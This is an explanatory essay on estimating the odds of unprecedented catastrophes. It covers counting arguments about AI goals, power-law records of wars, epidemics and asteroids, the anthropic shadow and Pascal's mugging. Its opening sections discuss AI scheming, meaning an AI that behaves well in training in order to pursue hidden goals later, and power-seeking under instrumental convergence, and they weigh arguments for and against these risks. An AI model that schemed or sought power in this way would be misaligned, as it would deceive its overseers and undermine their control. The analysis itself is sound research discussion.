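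A wide new search therefore makes the past a worse guide, but the share of lifeless outcomes is still not a good one, because the risk depends on which outcomes the search is more likely to reach. A 2026 essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that evidence may never settle this. Astronomers with different starting assumptions come to agree about an asteroid because each observation of its orbit bears on the chance of an impact. But a year without an AI catastrophe is about as likely if AI is safe as it is if disaster comes later. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and by the essay's reasoning even a thousand such years would not help.

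That is true of two theories that differ only about the final outcome, but few theories do. A theory that AI systems hide their aims, for example, predicts that researchers who examine them closely enough will find signs of it. The essay argues that people with different frameworks still draw opposite lessons from the same finding. If a new model discovers many security flaws, one person concludes that AI is getting out of control, and another concludes that governments will now take AI seriously and regulate it. People do argue this way, but both of these people can check whether governments then regulate AI.

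### The same argument about AI goals

The AI version of the argument is about possible goals rather than arrangements of matter. As *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* presents it, a superintelligent AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. So unless training selects strongly for human-friendly goals, the AI will probably have goals that lead to everyone's death.

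Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses a well-known variant. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue another goal later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate such behaviour, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. In that sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith preferred a "hazy" version, in which the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight because there seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer.

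In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied with a parody. A neural network overfits when it memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. For any set of training examples, far more functions fit them and fail on new ones than fit them and get new ones right. By the same reasoning, networks should nearly always overfit.

They illustrated this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers after training on only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Among the functions that get those 992 problems right, the fraction that also get at least half of the others right was too small for their software to compute. The network nevertheless learned to add numbers it hadn't seen. Networks can still fail in the way the parody predicts. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their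 training examples but no better than chance on others, and their weights were often close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference. They argued that it works for dice because people make dice so that each face comes up equally often. They also considered a restricted version from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who applies indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the rest. That version would justify counting goals if an AI had a distinct internal goal that explained its behaviour. They thought it more likely that the behaviour comes first and that "goal" is a label people give to patterns in it. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

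Critics answered that the parody should count the possible settings of the numbers inside a network, which training adjusts, rather than functions, because many settings can produce the same function. Suppose a network's memory holds eight million bits. A table of memorised answers might fill half of it and leave four million bits free to take any value, so 2^4,000,000 networks would contain the table. A short rule for addition might need only eight thousand bits, so 2^7,992,000 networks would contain the rule. By this count, networks that generalise vastly outnumber those that memorise, which is what experiments suggest. Real networks aren't laid out so neatly, but the example shows that the parody doesn't refute all counting arguments.

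The next question is whether a corrected count still favours bad goals. In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one commenter argued that it does, because an instruction that leaves the goal to be filled in by whatever happens to be in memory is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. A sceptic asked what the counting still contributed to the argument. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, one can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 60%, even though almost all possible guesses about that chance are wrong.

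The sceptic also cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on levels of a simple video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end. The AI learned to go right instead of going for the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. A vast number of strange rules would have fitted those levels too, and the AI learned none of them. The commenter replied that a capable schemer would do well in training whatever its goal, so good training results can't distinguish it from an honest system. This is a sound point about AIs that can already scheme, but it leaves open how likely training is to produce one.

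Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. In the book's online supplement, they argue that an AI might not pursue what its developers trained it to pursue because "there are many ways to perform well in training". For example, an AI that has learned to paint a barn red might have come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approval. Their main evidence is that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet most people show little interest in sperm and egg banks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a shorter version, the "Anna Karenina principle", which holds that there is only one way to specify an AI's objective correctly and many ways to get it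 wrong.

The barn example is a good reason to be unsure what an AI would do in a very different situation. Concluding that extinction is nearly certain would also require knowing that the AI's likely motives are dangerous. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, doubts that AI goals will be so alien, since developers first train these systems on a huge amount of human writing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a similar point about the range of human values in those texts. Carlsmith adds that existing success at generalising to unfamiliar situations gives some comfort even if an AI's inner drives are strange. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* goes further and objects that the book's thesis isn't rooted in evidence. Evolution is some evidence, since it is a real case in which a selection process produced motives that differed from its target. It is a weaker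 guide to how large the difference will be when developers can inspect the results and change the training.

An AI with odd goals would also need a reason to harm people. The reason usually given is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as power and survival, are useful for almost any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes this with an agent whose goals are random, in the sense that swapping the values it assigns to any outcomes gives an equally likely set of goals. He finds some truth in the idea, but also proves that without knowing an agent's goals, one often can't rank its options by how much power they give. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting near-absolute power.

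Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues on which most ways of assigning rewards to states favour keeping options open over shutting down. He objects that the result depends on how we divide up the states. Suppose an agent can either enter a single shutdown state or enter a room and settle in one of three other states. If we assign the rewards at random, shutting down is best a quarter of the time. Now replace the shutdown state with a region Thorstad calls Dreamland, made up of 97 harmless states in each of which the agent counts a different number of sheep. A Dreamland state is then best 97% of the time. If the number of states is a good guide to behaviour, developers could make AI safer just by adding more sheep-counting states. But if a sensible agent would see that these states are all much the same, the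 number of states was never a good guide. Thorstad also notes that an agent pursues the goals it has, whatever it would have done with other goals.

In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a defender of counting replied that the choice of space hardly matters, because friendly minds are a tiny share of almost any reasonable space. The post's author answered that only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible genomes for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, but natural selection has produced intelligent animals with legs many times. The author said nobody knows how hard it is to build a training process that is as reliable at producing AIs that don't kill us. The author still thought counting arguments are some evidence, but weaker evidence the less they resemble how developers actually train AI. The defender agreed that almost all the work lies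 in finding out how training changes the odds.

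## How often disasters of different sizes happen

Counts of past disasters give the bigness heuristic its best support, since we learn little about how often anything happens by counting possible arrangements of matter or possible goals. In almost every kind of disaster that people have tracked, large events are rarer than small ones. But how much rarer varies so widely that no single discount for size fits every kind.

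### Earthquakes, asteroids and the Pareto formula

In a typical year the world has about 1,300 earthquakes with magnitudes from 5 to 5.9, 130 from 6 to 6.9, 15 from 7 to 7.9, and one of 8 or more. In the 1940s Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter described this pattern with a formula that now bears their names, the Gutenberg–Richter law:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the number of earthquakes a year with magnitude M or more, a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. Each added unit of magnitude therefore makes an earthquake about ten times rarer.

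How steep this discount looks depends on how one measures size. Earthquake magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which one more unit means about 32 times as much energy. An earthquake two units larger releases 1,000 times as much energy but is only about 100 times rarer.

The sizes of many kinds of disaster roughly fit a formula named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it for incomes:

P(X > x) = (u / x)^α

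X is the size of an event, u is the smallest size to which the formula applies, and α is the exponent that sets how quickly events become rarer as size increases. The chance that an event exceeds 1,000 times the minimum size is 1,000^−α. This is about 3% if α is 0.5, 0.1% if α is 1, and one in a million if α is 2. For earthquake energies, α is about 0.67, so the chance is about 1%.

Such a distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning very large events are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Heights roughly follow a bell curve, and nobody on record has been twice as tall as the average man. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines an America where heights have the same average as now but follow a heavy-tailed distribution of this kind. One American would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

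Rocks from space follow a similar pattern. In 2002 Peter Brown and colleagues analysed eight and a half years of satellite records of meteors exploding in the atmosphere, and found an exponent of about 0.9 for the energy released. They estimated that a five-kiloton explosion happens about once a year, and one like the Tunguska explosion, which flattened a large area of Siberian forest in 1908, about once in 1,000 years. Astronomers no longer have to rely on a curve for the largest asteroids, because they have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide and calculated their orbits. None of the known ones has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next century.

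### Wars

In the 1940s, the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson argued that the sizes of wars follow a power law, also called the Pareto pattern. Clauset tested this on the 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003. Their battle deaths ranged from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16,634,907 in the Second World War. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he found an exponent of 0.53, give or take 0.07. His paper gives 1.53 because it uses the exponent for the probability density, which is always one higher. At this rate, a war a thousand times as deadly is only about 40 times rarer.

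Clauset's simulation gives a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in a hundred years, if the process that produces wars stays the same. The simulation picks the size of each new war at random from the 95 real ones, so the figure depends heavily on exactly one of them having been that large. The fitted curve gives a similar chance, about 37%. A new war starts every 1.91 years on average, so a century has about 52, of which about 28 should reach 7,061 deaths, and each of those 28 has a 1.6% chance of becoming as deadly as the Second World War.

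The drop in large wars since 1940 could be due to chance. There were 19 between 1823 and 1939 and only 5 between 1940 and 2003, which many people think shows that the process has changed. But Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changed, and 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful. He estimates that the current pattern would have to last about another hundred years before statisticians could distinguish it from chance. He doesn't claim that nothing has changed, and he finds it mysterious that the numbers look so stable when trade, technology and the number of states have changed so much.

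Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years with more than 3,000 casualties, including civilians. Their estimate corresponds to an exponent of about 0.67. Some of the death tolls are little more than guesses. Historians attribute 13 million deaths to the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, but Cirillo and Taleb think the true number could be ten times smaller. To see how much this matters, they made 100,000 copies of the data and randomly deleted up to a tenth of the larger conflicts from each. The exponent stayed below 1 in more than 99% of the copies.

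### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) studies 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. Their result corresponds to an exponent of about 0.62. This is much less certain than their figure for wars, since one standard error either way gives a range of 0.47 to 0.91.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and got an exponent of 0.34 for those with more than about 33,000 deaths. He also found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of deaths follows a bell curve, fits the data at least as well. A log-normal distribution can also have a heavy tail, but the probability of very large events falls faster than under a power law.

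With Corral's fitted values, the two curves give similar probabilities for moderately large epidemics. The chance that an epidemic on such a list kills more than a million people is about 18% under the power law and 21% under the log-normal. For an epidemic that kills four billion people, about half of humanity, the power law gives 1.1% and the log-normal 0.07%. The data can't show which curve is right, because the largest epidemic on the list, the Black Death, killed about 140 million.

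The list also has large gaps. Corral points out that the only epidemic it contains between 735 and 1485 is the Black Death. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* found 5,338 records of epidemics in a Chinese compendium, only 247 of them from before the Ming dynasty, and warned that better record-keeping may explain part of the later increase. Chroniclers are more likely to miss a small epidemic than a large one, so old records probably make large epidemics look too common relative to small ones.

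How often epidemics of a given size occur depends on how often epidemics break out, as well as on the distribution of their sizes. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled four centuries of data and found that the rate of outbreaks varies widely. Their estimate of the yearly probability of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza therefore ranges from 0.27% to 1.75%, depending on which part of the period since 1600 is considered.

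### Why the exponents differ

A simple model shows how a power law can arise. Suppose that a disaster of any size has a probability p of growing tenfold before it stops. To grow a thousandfold, it has to do this three times, which has a probability of p³. The sizes then follow a Pareto curve with an exponent of −log₁₀ p. If p is 32%, the exponent is about 0.5, and the probability of growing a thousandfold is about 3%. If p is 1%, the exponent is 2, and that probability is one in a million.

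So the exponent depends on how easily a disaster that is already large gets larger. An infected person can infect others, but someone who falls off a ladder rarely causes anyone else to fall. Cirillo and Taleb complain that policymakers and journalists nevertheless compare deaths from epidemics with deaths from falls, as if both were equally predictable.

The chance that a disaster will keep growing can also change with its size, as seems to happen in civil wars. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines how battle deaths changed from year to year in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. Overall, fighting was about as likely to intensify as to ease. Each additional year brought a 10% risk that deaths would roughly double and a 1% risk that they would rise at least tenfold. But civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to become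 less intense, while large wars between states did not.

The researchers then simulated civil wars by combining durations, first-year death tolls and year-to-year changes from real ones. The simulated wars closely matched the real ones in size, with fewer very large wars than Richardson's law would predict. Clauset and colleagues suggest that a civil war may run out of recruits, whereas a state can conscript more soldiers and bring in its allies. Their evidence about wars between states is weaker, because only 18 in their data lasted longer than a year. They had to adapt the civil-war model by making the initial death toll twenty times as large and letting the intensity change twice a year.

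Even within one war, different kinds of events can have different exponents. *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism* models an insurgency as armed groups that keep merging and splitting, and predicts an exponent of 1.5 for the sizes of individual attacks. With that exponent, only about one attack in 32,000 would exceed a thousand times the minimum size, compared with one in 40 for wars between states.

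The table below gives the exponents and what they imply for the largest events.

| Events and measure of size | Source | Exponent | How many times rarer events ten times as large are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics, deaths | Corral | 0.34 | 2.2 |
| Wars between states, battle deaths | Clauset | 0.53 | 3.4 |
| Epidemics, deaths | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.62 | 4.1 |
| Armed conflicts, casualties | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.67 | 4.6 |
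| Earthquakes, energy | Gutenberg–Richter law | 0.67 | 4.6 |
| Meteor explosions, energy | Brown and colleagues | 0.9 | 8 |
| Attacks in an insurgency, severity | *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism* (model) | 1.5 | 32 |

So in all of these cases larger disasters are rarer, as the bigness heuristic implies, but often only modestly. In the deadliest categories, events that kill ten times as many people are only two to five times rarer.

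We can't simply apply these exponents to a new kind of disaster. Someone designing a virus as a weapon might choose it because it spreads easily, so records of natural epidemics could be a poor guide to how far it would spread. If we know only that the exponent for a new hazard lies between 0.34 and 2, an event a thousand times larger could be anywhere from ten to a million times rarer. Even the right exponent would describe only how large such events tend to be once they start, not how often they start.

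### Beyond the largest recorded event

Each of these curves must end at some maximum size. An earthquake's magnitude depends on the length of the fault that slips. The strongest earthquake on record, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5, and geologists know of no fault long enough for a magnitude of 10. The death toll of a war or epidemic is limited by the number of people alive.

A fitted power law doesn't include this limit. If we extend Clauset's curve for wars far enough, it gives a 1.7% chance per century of a war with at least 8 billion battle deaths, roughly everyone alive, and a 0.8% chance of one with at least 32 billion. Clauset doesn't extend it nearly that far. The 0.8% figure is absurd, but the 1.7% figure has no better support, since 8 billion deaths is more than 400 times the toll of the deadliest war in his data.

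Cirillo and Taleb deal with the limit by stretching the scale so that the world population corresponds to infinity. This barely changes the value of any recorded event, and it avoids the problem that a Pareto distribution with an exponent below 1 has an infinite average. They conclude that pandemics carry "a marked potentially existential risk for humanity". But the way they stretch the scale gives an epidemic that kills everyone a probability of zero, while their fitted values imply that about one in 800 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths would kill 99% of humanity. The record contains no information about events that close to the limit, so a different way of handling the limit could fit the past just as well and give very different numbers.

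Marani and colleagues also go well beyond their data. Assuming it takes a year to develop and begin distributing a vaccine or treatment, they estimate that a pandemic that kills most of humanity now happens on average at least once every 12,000 years, a period thirty times as long as their record.

*Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone in all the environments where people live and left any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. The last 1% of humanity might be much harder to kill than the first 99%, because some people live on remote islands or in small isolated groups. But survivors who depended on farms and factories might not last long without them. Fitting a curve to past death tolls can't show which effect would be stronger.

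### Extinction and the record of survival

Humans have never gone extinct, so we can't measure how often it happens. The simplest way to estimate the probability of something that has never happened is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next trial. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, so the probability of extinction in the next century would be 1/2,002, or about 0.05%.

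The rule assumes that every century has the same unknown probability p of extinction, independently of the others, and that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely before we look at any evidence. The probability of surviving n centuries is (1 − p)^n. The estimate is the average of all the possible values of p, with each value weighted by how probable it makes our survival:

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

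where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

The assumption about p is hard to believe, because it implies that the first humans had a 50% chance of dying out within a century (the rule gives 1/2 when n is 0). After 2,000 centuries of survival, though, the assumption has fairly little effect on the estimate. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to very low and very high values of p, lowers the estimate from 0.05% to 0.025%.

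With a short record, the assumption matters much more. In a footnote to the handout *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg uses the same method to estimate the risk of nuclear war after 70 years without one. He gets an average of about 1.4% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.07% to 4.1%. For a three-year-old technology that has not caused a disaster, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of disaster in the next year, regardless of what the technology does.

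The rule doesn't take the size of the event into account. It gives extinction the same 0.05% probability as any trivial event that could have happened in each of the last 2,000 centuries but never did. The estimate for extinction is low only because humans have survived for so long.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the same record and assume a constant yearly extinction rate, but no prior. If the rate were one in 14,000, humans would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the researchers consider it almost certain that the true rate is lower. At one in 87,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been one in ten, and they think the true rate is probably below that too. Over the two million years since the genus *Homo* originated, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of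 survival is one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. This longer record is less clearly relevant to us, though, because other species of *Homo*, such as the Neanderthals, died out.

These limits apply only to natural hazards that have stayed the same or become less dangerous over that period, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years makes a natural extinction this century very improbable, but it is no evidence about the danger from nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, because our ancestors lived without them. The record for nuclear weapons began only in 1945. By the same calculation, a hazard that caused extinction at a rate of 2.8% a year would still have left humanity a one-in-ten chance of surviving the 81 years since then.

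### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers doubt that even the long record is reliable. People can only study the past of a planet on which people survived, so that past may contain fewer catastrophes than the true risk would lead them to expect. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic shadow* that estimates from past frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would leave no observers.

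Sandberg's handout illustrates this with a model in which a disaster strikes a planet with probability P and, if it strikes, makes the planet uninhabitable with probability Q. Suppose P is 50% and Q is 90%, and there are 1,000 planets. Disaster strikes 500 of them and makes 450 uninhabitable. That leaves 550 planets with observers, and only 50 of those have a disaster in their past. If the observers pooled their records, they would put the probability of a disaster at 50/550, or about 9%, when it was really 50%. In general, they would see a frequency of

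P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

and for a given P, the deadlier the disaster, the lower this is. With a Q of 10%, they would get about 47%, which is nearly right.

If this is correct, the absence of very large disasters from our past is weaker evidence than it looks. Sandberg therefore thinks we can't rely on craters on Earth to judge how often the worst asteroid impacts happen. He adds that histories without a nuclear war may look more peaceful than the underlying risk would suggest.

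Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could affect their results. In one of their models, intelligent observers appear by chance at a constant rate. Even if that rate is extremely low, the limits on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very likely, the few species that produced observers would mostly have done so early, so those observers would see a short past, whereas humans see a long one. The argument fails if observers always need a fixed time to evolve, say 195,000 years, because then every observer sees a long past however high the risk was. The researchers find this implausible because chance plays some part in almost every biological and cultural process.

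Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim more generally and argues that the shadow doesn't bias estimates from the historical record the way survivorship bias would. Toby Crisford had already objected in a 2022 post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, which is listed on the EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* page.

Sandberg's model can show how the shadow might disappear. Suppose the people of a planet with no past disasters want to know whether the chance of a disaster was 50% or 10%, with a lethality of 90% in either case. If they take their survival for granted, a past without disasters has a probability of 91% if the chance was 50%, and 99% if it was 10%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.09 in favour of the lower chance, which is hardly any evidence.

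But the planet was also more likely to remain habitable if disasters were improbable. The chance was 91% on the safe hypothesis and 55% on the dangerous one, a ratio of about 1.65. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.8, the same result they would get by ignoring the shadow and comparing the 90% and 50% chances of no disaster. The pooled estimate of 9% was too low because it left out the 450 planets where nobody survived to report a disaster.

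A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that survival isn't evidence, because nobody could have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie answered this kind of argument with the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

The remaining disagreement is about what the survivors have learned. If there are enough planets, some will have observers under either hypothesis, so the existence of observers somewhere is no evidence of safety. But the survival of this particular planet is evidence of safety, and people who count it can use the historical record in the ordinary way.

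Either way, the shadow has little effect on the curves for wars and epidemics, because many people survived those events and could record the deaths. For asteroids, the Moon's craters also provide a record that doesn't depend on anyone surviving an impact.

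## Priors that fall as the number of people affected rises

Records of past disasters often support only a modest discount for size, but the leverage penalty and the Doomsday argument give much steeper discounts without using any records. The leverage penalty puts the prior probability that one person can decide the fate of N people at about 1/N. The Doomsday argument reduces the probability that N humans will ever live, also in proportion to 1/N. Neither makes extinction less probable, and the Doomsday argument makes it more probable.

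### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky described the puzzle behind the leverage penalty in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger claims that our world is a computer simulation, which he calls the Matrix, and demands five dollars. If he doesn't get the money, he says, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is an exponential tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

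Most people would keep their five dollars. But a standard decision rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of five lives. By this rule, even a tiny chance that the mugger is telling the truth could justify paying him five dollars if he names a large enough number.

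The complexity penalty is not enough to defend against the mugger, even though it takes a long program to describe a world with outside simulators and a visitor who works for them. Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), explains that a number can grow far faster than its description. Suppose that the mugger's whole story takes 1,000 bits to describe, which gives it a prior of about 10^−301. If he offers to save a googol lives, or 10^100, the expected value is about 10^−201 lives, and we can ignore him. Now he raises his offer to a googolplex, or 10^(10^100). That number has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms, but a program can specify it with a few extra characters. Even if these add another 100 bits, the expected value is still practically a googolplex.

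Penalising programs for the time or memory they use would block the mugger's argument. But Yudkowsky pointed out that it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, because simulating a backdrop takes less memory than simulating real galaxies would.

Several people in the discussion of *Pascal's Mugging* replied that the possibilities cancel out, because the mugger is equally likely to kill everyone if he gets the money. Yudkowsky answered that they would have to cancel exactly, because if people carry out their threats even slightly more often than they do the opposite, the difference times 3↑↑↑↑3 outweighs everything else in the calculation.

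The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), retold the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in a quadrillion. The mugger then offers a quintillion days of happy life, and Pascal, whose expected gain is now a thousand days, hands over his wallet. Yudkowsky thinks these numbers are too small to pose a real problem, because he would give a random stranger less than one chance in a quintillion of having such powers. The number offered would have to be more like a googolplex to outweigh the complexity penalty. He regrets that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any appeal to high stakes, even when the probability isn't small.

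### The leverage penalty

In the same discussion, some people suggested that states of the world in which many people suffer should have a low prior probability. Robin Hanson thought it more promising to assume that such states have "a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect".

The reasoning behind this is a matter of counting. Suppose a hypothesis describes a world with N people whose fate depends on one of them. If all you knew was that you were somebody in that world, your chance of being the one who decides would be 1/N. So the prior probability that this world exists and that you are the one who decides is

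P(world) × 1/N

Having more deciders doesn't change this as long as each person's fate rests with only one of them. In a world of M people, at most M/N can then each decide the fate of N people, so the deciders make up at most 1/N of the population. The version in *Pascal's Muggle* allows some shared responsibility, which raises the limit to 100/N, but a factor of 100 hardly matters when N is a googolplex.

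The N lives at stake now cancel the 1/N in the prior. As long as the probability stays small, the expected number of lives that depend on you is about

N × P(world) × (1/N) × likelihood ratio = P(world) × likelihood ratio

The mugger therefore gains nothing by naming a larger number. He can raise the expected value only by offering better evidence.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that the prior should fall in exact proportion to the rise in the promised reward. If it fell more slowly, the mugger could always get the money by promising more. If it fell more quickly, someone might refuse to pay twenty dollars for one big promise but pay a penny 2,000 times for small promises that add up to the same thing. The argument against a faster fall is weak, because all 2,000 promises come from the same mugger, and anyone who thinks he is lying about one should expect him to be lying about the others.

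### How much evidence the penalty demands

A bit of evidence doubles the odds, so a prior of 1/N needs about log₂ N bits to reach even odds:

| People whose fate depends on you | Prior from the penalty alone | Bits needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 billion | 33 |
| 10^50 | 10^−50 | 166 |
| A googolplex | 1 in a googolplex | 3.3 × 10^100 |

People do get 33 bits of evidence. For example, hardly anyone alive could hold the position of a president with the authority to launch thousands of nuclear weapons, yet a president can easily confirm that he holds it.

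The figure of 166 bits is harder to judge, and Yudkowsky considers an even larger one. He supposes that the galaxies within our reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that this future depends on the roughly 10^11 humans who have lived so far, for at most about a century each. The prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10^−68, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. He thinks looking around a room provides enough, because only about 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries would contain experiences like ours. Believing that one is among the perhaps 10,000 people who do a lot to save that future takes only about 23 more bits.

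This works only if hardly anyone in the large future has such experiences by mistake. Suppose one century of life in 10^20 takes place in a convincing simulation of our time. Then there are 10^60 simulated centuries like ours and only 10^11 real ones, so somebody who seems to live in our time is almost certainly in a simulation. Yudkowsky accepts that simulations would dilute our influence, but says the penalty itself gives us no reason to believe in them. He also objects to people who accept a tiny prior and then dismiss all the evidence against it as possible self-deception. He argues that by that standard we couldn't even conclude that we live on Earth.

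*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises a more practical objection. Climate change may affect trillions of future people, so the penalty seems to imply that the prior probability that humanity can do anything about it is one in hundreds of billions or less. But a whole generation shares that responsibility. If eight billion people together decide the fate of a trillion, the chance of belonging to the deciding group is 1 in 125. The penalty depends on the number of people affected per decision-maker, so it is severe only when one person or a small group claims to decide for a vast number.

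### When no evidence would be enough

When a googolplex lives are at stake, the penalty may be too strong. In the story that gives *Pascal's Muggle* its title, the victim refuses to pay, and the mugger responds by tearing open the sky. People in the next street scream, but the victim still isn't persuaded. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes more than a googol bits of evidence, which is more than any brain can take in. It would always be more probable that the victim's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to fake the experience. So the penalty makes him certain, whatever he sees, that paying won't save a googolplex people.

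The story then moves to a physics institute, where a colleague has found simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if we destroy ourselves first, so the equations would give us influence over a googolplex lives, and anyone who accepts the penalty has to reject them. This example is more damaging to the penalty than the mugger is, because here the penalty outweighs ordinary scientific evidence.

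The believer's behaviour may be more sensible than his beliefs. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more probable if the mugger is telling the truth than if he is lying. The expected value of paying then rises from one life to a billion, so the believer pays, though he is still sure the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning "a bit suspicious".

Yudkowsky himself would doubt the prior. People with sound priors almost never see strong evidence for something they had given a probability of 10^−100, so anyone who does has probably set the prior wrong or overrated the evidence. He would revise the prior only if the sky really opened, since otherwise a mugger could make him revise it just by asking him to imagine that. This seems reasonable, but he admits that he hasn't fully specified the rule.

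### Bystanders and paperclips

Bystanders in the alley can also hear the mugger's promise and see the hole in the sky, but he hasn't offered them a choice. If the penalty applied only to the person with the five dollars, the bystanders could believe the mugger while that person could not, even though they all had the same evidence.

The counting argument can avoid this. If there are 20 people in the alley, a random member of a population of N has only a 20/N chance of being there, so the bystanders should be almost as surprised as the victim to find themselves next to someone with so much power. The penalty makes it improbable for anyone to be in such a rare place, whether or not they decide anything there.

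Counting people is less helpful when the stakes aren't people. Suppose a mugger promises a googolplex of paperclips to a machine built only to increase the number of paperclips. The machine could not have turned out to be one of the paperclips, so there are no N candidates for its position and no reason for a prior of 1/N. Bostrom's version has the same problem, because a single person would enjoy all the happy days.

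*Pascal's Muggle* suggests counting causal nodes, the points in a network of causes and effects, instead of people. In a finite network, only a tiny share of the nodes can each have a unique influence over a vast number of others. Paperclips and days of life also consist of causal nodes, so this restores the factor of 1/N. But it is less clear why the machine should reason as if it were a random node, because we have some idea of what it would mean to have been a different person but not a paperclip.

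### When expected values are finite

Expected values can be finite only if there is some limit on large stakes. Let p(N) be the probability that exactly N lives are at stake. The p(N) must sum to 1, and the expected number of lives at stake is the sum of N × p(N).

The probabilities p(N) can add up to 1 even when the expected number of people affected is infinite. If p(N) is 0.61/N², for example, the expected number is 0.61 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. If p(N) is 0.83/N³, the expected number is about 1.37. For power laws like these, the expected number is finite only if the probability falls faster than 1/N². The Pareto distributions for wars and epidemics fall too slowly to meet this condition.

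Even though probabilities must add up to 1, there can be arbitrarily large numbers N with a probability of 1/N or more. A complexity penalty, for example, gives most huge numbers almost no probability, but gives far more to those with short descriptions, such as a googolplex. These numbers are rare enough for the probabilities to add up to 1, but each one adds an enormous amount to the expected value.

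A leverage penalty of exactly 1/N isn't enough by itself either. Every N then contributes the same amount to the expected value, so the sum over infinitely many N is infinite. The penalty would also make cheap promises attractive. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the mugger offers to save N people for five dollars, and the other person haggles him down to N/500 people for a penny. The penalty gives that promise a probability of 500/N, so the other person gets one expected life for a penny.

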